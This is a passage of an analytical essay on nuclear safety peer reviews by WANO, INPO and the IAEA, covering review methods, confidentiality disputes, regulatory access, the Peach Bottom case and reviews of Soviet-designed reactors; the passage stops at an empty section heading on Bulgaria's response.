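WANO also reviews plants against ten traits of a healthy safety culture, including personal accountability, a questioning attitude, a respectful work environment, and conditions in which people feel free to raise concerns. These traits are easier to look for than "culture" in general, but reviewers still have to decide what behavior shows, for example, a questioning attitude during a night shift.

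The most detailed outside account of the method, *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), is now more than twenty years old. It was written for LearnSafe, a European research project on how nuclear organisations learn. The paper is based on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff in Paris, not on direct observation of reviews, so it is a better guide to how WANO meant the process to work than to what happened at the plants.

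A review at that time took about three weeks. The team spent the first on training and familiarisation, the second mainly on observing the plant, and the third on resolving open questions and writing. Two reviewers usually covered each area. When a reviewer brought an observation to the team, the others challenged it by asking "so what?", and the reviewer had to explain why it mattered for safety. The team leader also had to make blunt statements reasonably diplomatic. A representative who joined in the final week made sure the team agreed on the issues in its interim report.

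### Reviewing without a model of safety

Wahlström and colleagues called the method "bottom-up" because reviewers began with what they individually noticed and only then compared it with WANO's criteria. Their main criticism was that WANO had no explicit model of what makes a plant safe. Each reviewer relied on an unstated model, formed largely by experience and incidents at their own plant. This helped reviewers see things that no checklist would have included, but it made it hard to say what should count as an observation. A practice that looks odd on its own may also make good sense given how the plant does things overall.

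The "so what?" test helps with this only up to a point. It removes trivial observations, but the people judging the answer have the same kind of background as the person giving it. If everyone on the team has come to accept a risk, nobody will be able to say why it matters. WANO staff told the researchers that some reviewers held very strong opinions because of the country or company they came from. A mixed team can correct such a bias when its members disagree, but nobody will challenge an assumption that the whole industry shares. Wahlström and colleagues suggested occasionally inviting safety managers from airlines, chemical companies or hospitals. However, these outsiders would have less of the practical knowledge that makes a peer reviewer useful.

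They also proposed that WANO work out a set of necessary conditions for safe work, similar to the technical limits within which every plant must run its reactor. The ten traits partly serve this purpose, but a list does not show how the traits produce safety, or how much of one trait can make up for a lack of another.

Reviewers kept making the same observations. Wahlström and colleagues suggested several reasons: the findings may have been too abstract for people to connect with their daily work, the underlying conflicts may have had no good solution, or the plants may simply have been too busy. WANO's staff confirmed the problem but had no clear view of how best to address it. The Torness finding is an IAEA example, but it shows how the first explanation could apply. "Improve the consistency of use" is valid but general, and an engineer reading a gauge may not see that it applies to him.

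Wahlström and colleagues also foresaw the opposite problem, in which plants become so familiar with the reviewers' questions that reviewers find very little. They suggested that WANO might then rely more on discussions between colleagues about what produces good performance. This would probably suit well-run plants with curious managers, but managers who are reluctant to change can forget a discussion more easily than a photograph of an oil leak.

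## Who may read the findings

The regulator learns an OSART team's findings before the team leaves the plant. Regulatory staff join the plant's managers at the exit meeting on the last morning, where each reviewer presents the results for one area. WANO, by contrast, reports its findings in confidence.

### What the IAEA releases

An OSART mission produces several kinds of written material. In its 2022 guidelines, the IAEA sets a separate rule for each:

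| Material | Rule |
|---|---|
| Technical notes, which the team writes on site | The plant's manager gets a copy before the exit meeting, and the IAEA treats the notes as restricted documents |
| Mission report, with all the findings | It goes first to the state that requested the mission, the host's senior managers, the regulator and the IAEA's own staff. The IAEA lifts the restriction 90 days after submitting the report to the state, unless the state asks to keep it |
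| Good practices | The IAEA publishes them immediately after the mission |
| Findings in OSMIR, the IAEA's database of mission results | The IAEA enters them only if it has lifted the restriction on the report |

A plant can't fix much in ninety days, and the follow-up visit usually comes 12 to 18 months after the mission. A report released on schedule therefore describes weaknesses that the plant's managers are probably still working on. This is uncomfortable for them, but it makes the report useful to a local council or a journalist.

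Even after the restriction is lifted, the IAEA seeks separate consent before posting the full report on its website, and it encourages hosts and regulators to give it. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, many hosts post the reports themselves, and the main conclusions of released reports appear in the agency's online calendar of reviews. The database covers released missions since 1991, but the IAEA shares it only with people and organisations in the nuclear industry, on request.

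The state decides whether to withhold a report, so a plant manager who wants one kept private has to persuade somebody in government. That may not be difficult where the government owns the operator. The IAEA says that many hosts publish their reports, but not how many reports states have kept restricted. Counting the missions with no conclusions in the calendar would give a rough upper limit, since some conclusions may be missing for other reasons.

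The public probably sees a flattering picture of the plants. The IAEA publishes good practices whatever the state decides about the rest, so a plant's strengths can be on the IAEA's website while its weaknesses stay in a restricted file. The IAEA also prepares a press release only if the host state requests one. News stories about OSART missions will therefore tend to come from countries that wanted the publicity.

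### What WANO promises

WANO signs a confidentiality agreement with each member, as its then chief executive, Peter Prozesky, explained in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. A third party with a legitimate reason to see the information can see it after also signing an agreement.

The secrecy covers praise as well as criticism. If well-run plants could publish their reviews, people would soon take a plant's silence as a sign that its review was bad.

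After the Fukushima accident, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish reviews as the IAEA does. They decided that WANO could be open about why and how it works, but not about what it finds. A state can keep an IAEA OSART report restricted for as long as it likes, so Prozesky overstated the contrast between the two organisations in saying that the IAEA was required to publicise its OSART findings.

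Prozesky mainly argued that WANO can be "far more aggressive and forthright" towards weak plants if it knows that its words will stay confidential. He also expected station staff to disclose fewer weaknesses if the reports became public. In an earlier interview with Nuclear Engineering International, he had said that WANO looks for gaps between a plant's performance and excellence, while national regulators make sure the plant meets the minimum. On this view, the public does not need WANO's reports because regulators already guard against real danger.

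This last argument holds only if the regulator would learn of a real danger without WANO's help, or can read what WANO wrote. The United States has the best-documented arrangement for letting a regulator read such reports.

### How the American regulator reads the reports

In April 1990, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives complained to the NRC that it had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without first reviewing certain INPO reports about the plant's safety. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, described the episode in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

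The NRC replied that its staff did not need to read every INPO document, because utilities already had to report significant violations and deficiencies. It also called the two bodies' assessments of the plant generally compatible, according to the NRC's index entry for the reply. The NRC had nevertheless changed its rules by August.

The new rules required the NRC's senior resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, to promptly read every INPO evaluation of their plant. They had to check that INPO's results broadly matched the NRC's own, and that the utility had reported any significant safety issue INPO had found. But they could not take the evaluation away, copy it or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

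The ban on copying is probably meant to keep the evaluations from becoming US government records, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the NRC's inspection manual, if an inspector copies a company's document, even by transcribing it into notes, the copy becomes NRC property and falls under the act.

The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO kept this arrangement and extended it to WANO's peer reviews of American plants. Inspectors could read the reports on site, and NRC managers could read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. NRC staff could also watch an INPO evaluation if the host agreed, though normally not in the region where they worked as inspectors.

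Under its agreement with INPO, the NRC would step in to get an INPO finding corrected only if the finding involved a significant safety problem and the NRC had no other reasonable way to meet its legal duties. If a utility discovered a violation through INPO's work, the NRC would treat it as one the utility had found itself, presumably so that utilities would not regret letting INPO review them. The agreement was not legally binding, and the NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required.

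In principle, this lets the regulator learn about a hazard without INPO having to inform on its members, but how much the regulator learns in practice is unclear. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors already knew about any significant problem. They could not name a case in which reading an evaluation had led the NRC to follow up. The evaluations may have contained nothing new, or inspectors may have had little reason to read them closely because they could neither copy nor cite them.

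### Insurers and other companies

INPO's evaluations were confidential, but in 1991 INPO gave them to its member utilities and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities sponsor to insure their property and the cost of replacement electricity. The industry's liability insurers did not receive copies. GAO also lists NEIL among the insurers without access, but this looks like a mistake.

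NEIL also received INPO's reports on operating events, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991), an opinion by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. INPO also sent copies to equipment vendors whose products the reports mentioned and to outside contractors who needed them to make repairs.

If GAO's main account is right, NEIL could read about weaknesses in a plant it insured against damage, but the insurers that covered harm to other people could not. Those insurers had at least as much reason to want the information. The most likely explanation is that the utilities controlled NEIL and trusted it to keep the findings confidential.

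WANO's results also circulate among the chief executives of its member companies, who meet in private every two years and share how the industry is performing. Prozesky told World Nuclear News that this helps to put pressure on those who need to improve. WANO gives each chief executive a numerical score after a review. A manager whose plant does badly may therefore have to face competitors without having to face the people who live near the plant.

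### Critical Mass v. NRC

In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, an American campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO reports in its files. The reports described events at nuclear plants, analysed the causes, and sometimes recommended changes to other utilities. They were not plant evaluations. INPO had been sending them to the NRC since 1982 on the understanding that the NRC would not pass them on. The NRC refused the request, citing Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential commercial information.

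The courts first applied a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. The test treated commercial information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it. The argument in *Critical Mass* was mostly about the first of these effects.

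INPO said it would stop giving the reports to the NRC if the public could get them, but it did not claim it would stop writing them or sending them to its members. The NRC conceded that it had the legal power to demand the reports, so it could not lose access altogether. The remaining question was whether the reports would get worse, because plant employees might say less to INPO's analysts if they expected the public to read the result.

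This is the candour argument, and the party making it had to prove it in court. The NRC won in the trial court in 1986 and 1990, but an appeal panel sent the case back both times. In 1991, the panel found no basis for thinking that disclosure would significantly damage the NRC's effectiveness by harming its relationship with INPO. It asked for more evidence about the quality of the reports, including testimony from working-level employees.

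The case ended without a ruling on any such testimony, because the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear it and changed the test. On 21 August 1992, the court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies must give the government, but held that information they give voluntarily is confidential if it is "of a kind that the provider would not customarily make available to ...". INPO's reports easily met this standard.

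The majority reasoned that the government needs to be able to rely on information that companies must supply, while it needs companies to keep providing the information they volunteer, as the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

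The majority treated the reports as voluntary even though the NRC could have demanded them. An agency could therefore keep volunteered documents secret, even though it might have had to release the same documents if it had demanded them. The rule is also somewhat circular, because INPO's practice of keeping its reports secret became the legal reason for keeping them secret. The Supreme Court has since ruled on Exemption 4 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, so the 1992 rule may no longer apply.

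### Does secrecy make reviews more candid?

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour has come mostly from people whose organisations benefit from secrecy. INPO officials told GAO that disclosure would make utilities less open and less willing to cooperate. They also said a company answering to the public would defend its finances and reputation, and would aim to meet the rules rather than exceed them. These effects are plausible, but INPO was predicting them rather than reporting what had happened.

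The IAEA's published report on Torness includes embarrassing facts, such as the wrongly ticked pressure reading and the green indicator for oil leaks, so publication evidently did not keep them out. The report also offers some evidence that publication may have softened the conclusions drawn from them.

The soft tone of the IAEA's reports may have causes other than publication, such as the need to agree the draft findings with the host. If WANO's reports were harsher, its stricter standard might explain the difference just as well as secrecy would. Wahlström and colleagues also described WANO team leaders who were diplomatic even in reports that nobody intended to publish.

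Outsiders who have seen the industry's confidential reviews disagree about how tough they are. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, considers INPO's process far more intrusive than his own agency's. The NRC staff who spoke to GAO around 1990 thought the written findings were very general. Both views could be right if INPO's reviewers criticize plants more harshly in person than in writing, or if INPO has become tougher since then.

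A few confidential reviews have become public. After a freedom-of-information request, the NRC released INPO evaluations of the Hatch, Browns Ferry and Fort St. Vrain plants from the early 1980s, which are in its public library. Comparing them with the first OSART reports would reveal little about WANO today. A better test would be to compare WANO and OSART reports on the same plants from about the same time, and see which serious weaknesses appear in only one report. WANO could let a researcher do this under its rule for third parties.

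Secrecy also protects some people's candour more than others'. A technician who is afraid to admit that his crew skips a step probably fears his supervisor more than a newspaper, and his managers will read the confidential report anyway. Leaving out names, as OSART reviewers do, protects him more than keeping the report from the public. Secrecy does more for the company's executives, who answer to investors, politicians and neighbours. Their openness matters too, because they decide how much help the reviewers get, but the argument for secrecy is less sympathetic when it is mainly about them.

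The American arrangement is evidence against Engkvist's version of the argument, in which openness depends on keeping the findings from the regulator as well as the public. The US regulator's inspectors have been reading INPO's evaluations for decades, and every nuclear utility still belonged to INPO when the *Critical Mass* case was decided. Plants can evidently tolerate the regulator reading their evaluations, at least when it has promised not to copy them and normally not to act on them. The American experience provides little evidence about whether plants would also tolerate the public reading them.

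### What outsiders lose

People living near a plant cannot find out from WANO whether its reviewers found serious weaknesses, or whether the managers dealt with them. They cannot compare their plant with others either, since the managers of a badly run plant and those of an excellent one can both say that WANO has reviewed their plant.

Secrecy does the public more harm when private reviews replace part of the government's work, as they sometimes have. In 1981, the NRC sent special teams of experienced inspectors to 10 plants to examine how well managers controlled the work. The next year, it decided to cut these inspections to about three to six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in the 2007 agreement, the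 NRC again said it intended to minimise inspections that duplicated INPO's work, where it considered this appropriate.

When the NRC learns of a problem that could affect several plants, it can send utilities an information notice, which the public can also read. It was issuing about 90 a year when GAO investigated. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

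In one of these cases, three plants had incorrect settings on a type of relief valve, which could make the valve leak or discharge too much and so disable the safety system connected to it. NRC staff were drafting a notice about the problem in February 1990, but dropped it when INPO sent its own report to the utilities. The utilities got the warning, but the public did not learn that the problem might affect other plants.

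The loss was limited to the judgement that connected individual events, because utilities still had to report the events themselves to the NRC, and those reports were public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the subject. The 2007 agreement only partly met this recommendation. It barred the NRC from withholding a warning solely because INPO had already dealt with the issue, but allowed the NRC to take INPO's warning into account.

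The more serious worry is that a regulator may never hear about a hazard that reviewers have found. The American rules guard against this, but WANO's general rule does not. In a country without an arrangement like the American one, the regulator depends on the operator to pass on the problem, or has to know that there is something worth asking about, then ask to see the report and sign for it.

Prozesky's division of labour between regulators and WANO is weakest in these countries. A WANO team looking for ways a plant falls short of excellence may find that it falls below the minimum, and a weak regulator is more likely than others to have missed this. Letting regulators everywhere read WANO's reports on site would deal with much of this problem while keeping the reports from the public. It would not help if a regulator read about a hazard and did nothing, because nobody else outside the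 industry would know that the regulator had been told.

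## What pushes an operator to act on the findings

The reviewers' advice is not binding, so a plant manager can decline to act on it. A manager who does act either agrees with the findings or expects trouble for ignoring them. That trouble might come from the regulator, the reviewers on their return visit, the heads of other nuclear companies or, in the United States, the company's insurer.

### The OSART follow-up

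The host and the team leader agree on the dates of the follow-up visit at the exit meeting, so managers hear the findings and learn when they will have to answer for them on the same morning. The visit usually comes 12 to 18 months later and lasts four or five days. One to four of the original reviewers return with the team leader and the deputy. The IAEA sends the same people for consistency. They also remember what the plant looked like before, which makes it harder for the operator to pass off a cosmetic repair as a real one.

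About three months ahead, the IAEA sends the plant a copy of the original report with space under each finding for a reply. In one or two pages per finding, the managers give the root cause, their plan, their progress so far and their evidence that the measures are working. The reviewers read the replies before they travel, check them on site, and give each finding one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What it means under the IAEA's 2022 guidelines |
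|---|---|
| Issue resolved | The plant has taken all necessary actions against the root cause, and has not merely removed the examples the team listed. A management review has confirmed that the cause is gone, and the plant has taken steps to check that it does not return. The verdict also covers a finding that no longer applies, for example because the operating organisation has changed. |
| Satisfactory progress to date | The plant has determined the root cause and taken actions that give "a high level of confidence" of a solution within a reasonable time. It could not reasonably have finished sooner, because the problem is complex or needs long-term work. The verdict also covers temporary or informal solutions, and solutions too recent for a full assessment. |
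| Insufficient progress to date | The actions taken or planned do not lead to the conclusion that the plant will resolve the finding within a reasonable time. This includes findings on which the plant has done nothing, unless the team has withdrawn them. |

The top verdict is demanding, but it relies partly on a review by the plant's managers confirming that the cause has gone. The middle verdict is a forecast. A plant can earn it before much has changed on site if it has found the cause, committed the money and ordered the equipment. The guidelines do not provide for another visit to check whether the forecast came true. The middle verdict is fair to a plant waiting for a part with a long delivery time, but it also helps one whose enthusiasm will fade once the reviewers leave.

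The team judges self-identified issues against the plant's own action plan. A modest plan is easier to complete, but the original reviewers must have accepted it first.

A plant may also have started work too late for anyone to tell yet whether it is helping. In exceptional cases, the IAEA and the host can then agree on a "staged approach", in which the team withholds its verdict and returns about a year later.

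If a significant number of findings show insufficient progress, for example more than half of ten or more, the IAEA recommends that the state invite another follow-up a year later. A plant with 19 findings, as Torness had, could neglect nine and stay below that threshold. The IAEA can offer a support mission or a workshop before the second follow-up, but the state can decline both.

The regulator already knows the findings and also receives the follow-up report. A competent, independent regulator can order the plant to carry out a recommendation it has neglected, and this is probably the strongest pressure that an OSART mission creates. If the regulator is weak, the plant may have little to fear beyond embarrassment.

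### INPO's grades

The American utilities chose to put pressure on chief executives more personally. At a workshop in 1983, INPO gave each chief executive indicators for his plants, including its opinion of their overall performance. This developed into a numerical grade, which INPO gives the chief executive privately after each evaluation. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 1 as excellent and a 5 as meaning that the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced.

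INPO may since have dropped the lowest grade. Bradshaw (2021), in a union newsletter item about an evaluation at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, gives the scale as 1 to 4. He also told his members that their plant was a 2 and might become a 1, so the workforce knows at least some of these confidential grades.

The chief executives learn each other's grades at a conference that INPO usually holds in November. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which was considering INPO as a model for oil companies, described the procedure in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site. A chief executive with a plant graded 4 had to explain himself on the spot. At a dinner for all the guests, INPO congratulated only the plants graded 1.

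About 40 percent of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. With 66 sites, the executives had perhaps seven to ten plants to worry about. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book on INPO the commission quotes, wrote that the industry had united partly against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". An executive explaining a 4 therefore faces people whose businesses his plant could ruin. They may also offer to lend him staff. The commission thought their attention helped the industry get rid of poor managers.

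INPO still holds the conference. In November 2025 David Wright, then chair of the NRC, took part in a public conversation there, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

A grade that competitors have seen is harder for an executive to ignore than a written finding, which he can dispute or forget. But the grade also gives his staff a reason to hide weaknesses from the reviewers, and INPO keeps its reports confidential to prevent this.

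### Insurance and the threat of suspension

A bad grade can also cost money. NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, charges lower premiums for plants with top ratings. The oil spill commission thought that insurance gave utilities a tremendous incentive to carry out INPO's recommendations, but gave no figures for the difference in premiums. The discount may be small compared with the cost of a major repair.

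The risk of losing insurance altogether is probably more persuasive. NEIL requires a plant's owner to be an active member of INPO or to show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. Nobody had tried the alternative when the commission wrote, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss withdrawing insurance from any company that left INPO.

If a member does not respond to INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to obtain. By 2007, INPO had never done so. The threat may work very well, or INPO may be reluctant to carry it out. The best-documented test of the earlier steps took place at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO went as far as the board.

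### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's reviewers found clear signs of decline at the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant. They told executives at its operator, Philadelphia Electric, that they were worried about supervision, standards and the plant's "culture". INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described this history in a letter that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. According to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by TMIA, a local campaign group, the reviewers counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986, after operators mishandled the control rods, Pate met the chief executive privately. The NRC was also unhappy, and its chairman met the chief executive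 that November. INPO evaluated the plant again that autumn, found some improvement and improved the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators heard allegations that essentially all the control room operators had been inattentive or asleep at some point in the preceding months.

The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate, in his letter, attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but that was evidently not the rule in 1986, when Peach Bottom received a 5 and kept running. INPO had been warning the company for more than two years by the time the regulator closed the plant.

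INPO had more influence on what followed. At the chief executive's request, it assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987, the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate then told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that the company had not changed its basic approach to managing its nuclear plants and any improvements were unlikely to last.

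The executives still treated the trouble as a problem at the plant rather than at headquarters. In September, INPO again rated the plant 5. When INPO presented more criticism in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why he was hearing about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December, the company refused to show INPO the records of its investigation. Pate insisted that INPO, as a safety organisation, had an "inherent right" to know the relevant facts, and after a long conversation the company relented. INPO's representative found about seven inches of paper, mostly interviews, with no written summary or conclusions. The records described worse conduct than the company had admitted, including an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

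On 11 January 1988, Pate sent the board committee a letter with his history of the case and his recommendations. Joseph Rhodes of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) recalled in a letter to the NRC that INPO then asked for Pate's letter to be made public because the situation was so serious. When Austin forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019). The chief executive, J. L. Everett, was still in office on 12 February, when he pledged his personal support in Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). A letter in the NRC's files shows that the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, by August.

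INPO's influence is hard to separate from the regulator's. The NRC had kept the reactors shut for nine months before Pate wrote his letter, and it had rejected the claim that the problems were confined to the plant. The company was already looking for an outsider to run its nuclear operations. But Austin resigned only 23 days after the letter, and INPO had told the directors plainly that their executives were part of the problem. Most likely, the shutdown made the directors willing to listen, and INPO then told them what had to change.

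The case counts against the view that confidentiality makes peer reviewers effective. INPO criticised the company privately for three years without getting the changes it wanted. The company's leadership changed after the regulator closed the plant and INPO asked for its criticism to be published.

### WANO's scores and quarterly checks

WANO introduced its own numerical scores only after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Until then, only American plants and others connected with the Atlanta centre had such ratings. WANO uses the same scale of 1 to 5 as INPO's older grades, Prozesky told World Nuclear News in 2017.

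Prozesky hoped the scores would make members more accountable to each other. He said in EPRI Journal that he would like to see chief executives discussing their ratings, which suggests that they did not yet do so routinely. He did not say whether they see each other's scores at WANO's general meeting. That meeting takes place only every two years, while INPO's executives meet every year.

WANO does impose some duties on its members. After a major event, it can issue recommendations that every member must carry out, and its reviewers check whether they have. Members must also report events at their own plants, but Prozesky said that some reactors still reported nothing for a year. WANO responds by assessing the plant's reporting habits and trying to improve them. This is a mild response, given that the plant may be hiding problems.

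WANO used to follow up its reviews after two years. Engkvist told World Nuclear News that this was too infrequent to show whether a plant's action plans were working, which is one reason WANO introduced its quarterly monitoring. WANO now uses the results to place each plant in an "engagement category" based solely on the plant's performance, but its public description does not name the categories. If a plant has struggled with a problem for a long time, WANO asks its other members whether anyone has solved it or tried something that failed.

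A plant that does badly therefore receives more attention and help. This should work well if the managers want to improve but do not know how. It is less likely to work if they disagree with the findings or cannot get the money to act on them. In 2017, Prozesky said that pressure from energy markets was making operators in a few countries less determined to finish the improvements they had begun after Fukushima.

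### Why WANO has less hold over its members

INPO's members all answer to the same regulator. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require a company to report, it must make sure someone reports it. WANO's members answer to regulators in more than 30 countries, which differ in their powers and in how much they know about WANO's findings. A manager who ignores WANO may or may not have a regulator who would order a shutdown like the one at Peach Bottom.

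WANO's members also appear to share no insurer that could make membership a condition of cover. A government that owns nuclear plants may pay for any accident damage itself, so a threat to raise its premium would have little effect.

State ownership also makes it harder to go over a chief executive's head. Pate could appeal to the directors of a private company whose reactors were idle. The head of a state-owned operator may answer to a minister, who does not belong to WANO and may have other reasons to keep the plant running. Some ministers will take a warning more seriously than a company's directors would, because they would have to answer for an accident. But WANO has to rely on their goodwill, and Engkvist acknowledged that it cannot negotiate with nations.

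Peer pressure also works best among people who know each other. Many leaders of the American industry, including INPO's first president, came from the nuclear navy. INPO's Jeff Place told Nuclear News that he had started there as an enlisted machinist's mate. Rhodes complained to the NRC that its chairman, two of Philadelphia Electric's new nuclear executives and the utility's newest director were all former admirals. He worried that they were settling the plant's future in private. Such closeness makes a colleague's contempt hard to bear, though it can also make a regulator too friendly. WANO's 2017 general meeting drew people from 34 countries and areas, and most of them probably had much less in common.

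WANO's hardest problem is what to do with a member that refuses to change. An expelled operator would lose WANO's help and its database of events, but would keep its reactors and its national licence. The other members would lose their access to the plant that most threatened them. Because members depend on each other, they have as strong a reason to keep a bad operator in as to put pressure on it. INPO has the same problem, but an American utility that lost its membership might also lose its insurance, so INPO can credibly threaten expulsion without intending to carry it out.

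It is unclear whether WANO has ever suspended or expelled a member. Engkvist said in late 2022 that all commercial operators belonged to it, so any operator it had expelled must have rejoined or stopped running reactors by then. The war in Ukraine had already severely tested WANO's unity, because fighting had reached the Zaporizhzhia plant and the Russian operator was involved there. WANO kept its Ukrainian and Russian members, and Engkvist stayed in regular contact with both. At a meeting in Prague, the members asked WANO to do more at Zaporizhzhia, and some weeks later he was still trying to work out what it could do.

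## Reviews at Soviet-designed and Russian-run plants

Until the late 1980s, Western engineers saw little of how the Soviet Union and its allies ran their nuclear plants. Within a few years, foreign teams were reviewing these plants and giving some of the harshest criticism that international reviewers had ever delivered. Several of the governments that invited them needed Western money, and some wanted to join the European Union, which makes it harder to tell what the reviewers themselves achieved.

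### How the plants opened to visitors

The most common Soviet design outside the Soviet Union was the VVER, which is similar to the pressurised-water reactors used in the West. The IAEA had few opportunities to help the countries that ran VVERs in the early 1980s, but this changed after Chernobyl. According to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, a survey from the mid-1990s, the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov described the accident in detail at an IAEA meeting in August 1986 and said that his country wanted international cooperation on safety. In 1988, the IAEA began a project to analyse the safety of VVERs, and it later expanded the project to include review missions to the plants (Zyszkowski 1993, in the agency's bulletin). Also in 1988, Hungary became the first country in Eastern Europe to ask for an IAEA review.

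WANO started with exchange visits. By the end of 1995, every nuclear plant in Eastern Europe had sent managers or chief engineers to visit Western plants and had hosted Western colleagues in return. A visit is easier to agree to than a review, because visitors don't give the plant a list of its faults.

WANO set up a pilot programme of voluntary peer reviews in 1991, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and sent its first team to Paks in Hungary the following year. The timeline in WANO (2019), the association's anniversary review, gives the year and the plant but not the team's members or findings, as one would expect given that WANO keeps its reviews confidential.

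It is also unclear why WANO began at Paks, where an accident later damaged fuel in 2003. Hungary had already shown that it was willing to invite foreigners, and the plant's VVER-440/213 reactors were substantially safer than the previous model. A successful review there would have shown that the programme worked in the former Eastern bloc, without WANO having to start at a plant in serious trouble. But Paks may simply have volunteered.

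### The ten oldest reactors

By then, the IAEA had gone to the plants that worried Western experts more. Ten reactors of the older type, the VVER-440/230, were operating in 1991: four at Kozloduy in Bulgaria, two at Bohunice in Czechoslovakia, and two each at Novovoronezh and Kola in Russia. The three governments had asked the agency for help.

The IAEA reviewed the design first. In February 1991, 32 experts from ten countries and three international organisations went through it with 25 Soviet specialists, according to the IAEA's *The extrabudgetary project on the safety of WWER-440/230 plants* (1991). A well-designed plant has several backups for each important safety system, which work in different ways and are kept apart so that one fire or flood can't disable them all. Some systems in these reactors had too little of this protection, and the designers had analysed only a narrow range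 of possible accidents. The experts also found large differences between plants of nominally the same type, so reviewers had to visit each site.

Teams of about 15 people then spent about three weeks at each plant, examining both its design and how people worked. This went further than an ordinary OSART mission, which mainly judges how a plant is run. At Bohunice, in April, the reviewers found that the plant had improved significantly on the original design, though safety equipment was still not adequately separated. They asked for better operating procedures, better emergency planning, and more information for operators when reactor conditions were changing. Teams reviewed Kozloduy in June and the two Russian plants in late summer and autumn. Other IAEA teams studied past mishaps at the same plants, and their advisers recommended looking more systematically for root causes.

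Experts from 21 countries took part, according to Niehaus and Lederman's 1992 summary of the results in the IAEA's bulletin. The reviewers identified about 100 safety issues and sorted them into four grades of seriousness. Nearly 60 percent were serious enough to need immediate attention. The old reactors were less sensitive to disturbances than other types and had been available to produce electricity more of the time. But Niehaus and Lederman thought that the operators would need special interim precautions to justify running them even for a short period.

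The IAEA estimated that the whole project would cost about $3 million in 1991 and 1992, and it struggled to raise even that. Spain pledged $300,000 on the condition that the money be spent on Spanish experts and equipment.

### What the reviewers found at Kozloduy

Kozloduy is near the Danube in northern Bulgaria. An IAEA team that visited in 1990 learned of several serious incidents, including one that had contaminated groundwater on the site. The team also found that 217 workers had received excessive doses of radiation over the life of the plant, according to *Kozloduy Operating History*, a page by PNNL, an American government laboratory. Conditions then got worse. *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) reports that Russian technicians left in the spring of 1991 after a dispute over wages.

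The team that arrived in June 1991 reviewed 11 areas and found serious deficiencies in them at all four older units. The existing safety equipment was in poor condition and would not have been adequate in an accident. Operators had too little training, emergency procedures were inadequate, and fire hazards were serious. The reviewers also reported a general lack of safety culture.

Their list of physical defects filled 13 densely typed pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Need Overrules Safety Fears at Bulgarian Nuclear Plant* (1992). It included broken ladders, missing fire doors, unlabelled switches, and important electrical cables draped over sharp metal edges. In some places, only wire grating covered two-foot holes in the concrete floor. Many fires had broken out at the plant, some in storerooms and broom closets.

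Visitors are good at finding defects such as holes in the floor, which can be noticed without understanding reactors. The staff must have walked past these defects every day, and had either stopped seeing them or given up hope of getting them repaired. The reviewers also found that the managers did not know some of the design limits of the reactor core, because the Soviet designers had kept them secret. The reviewers could do less about this problem. Without the figures, the IAEA's team could not determine whether staying within the limits would keep the reactor safe, and it told the plant to get them from the designers.

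When a reporter spoke to about a dozen employees and relatives the following March, none said they feared a dangerous accident. Vladimir Yovtchev, who headed the reactor department at one of the newer units, agreed with the reviewers that the plant had too many bosses and nobody clearly in charge. Tzvetan Popov, a director of the repair works, first blamed the alarm on sensational journalism. As he walked the reporter to the gate, he said he would have shut down the old reactors if the choice had been his, but that Bulgaria could not do without their electricity.

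### How Bulgaria responded

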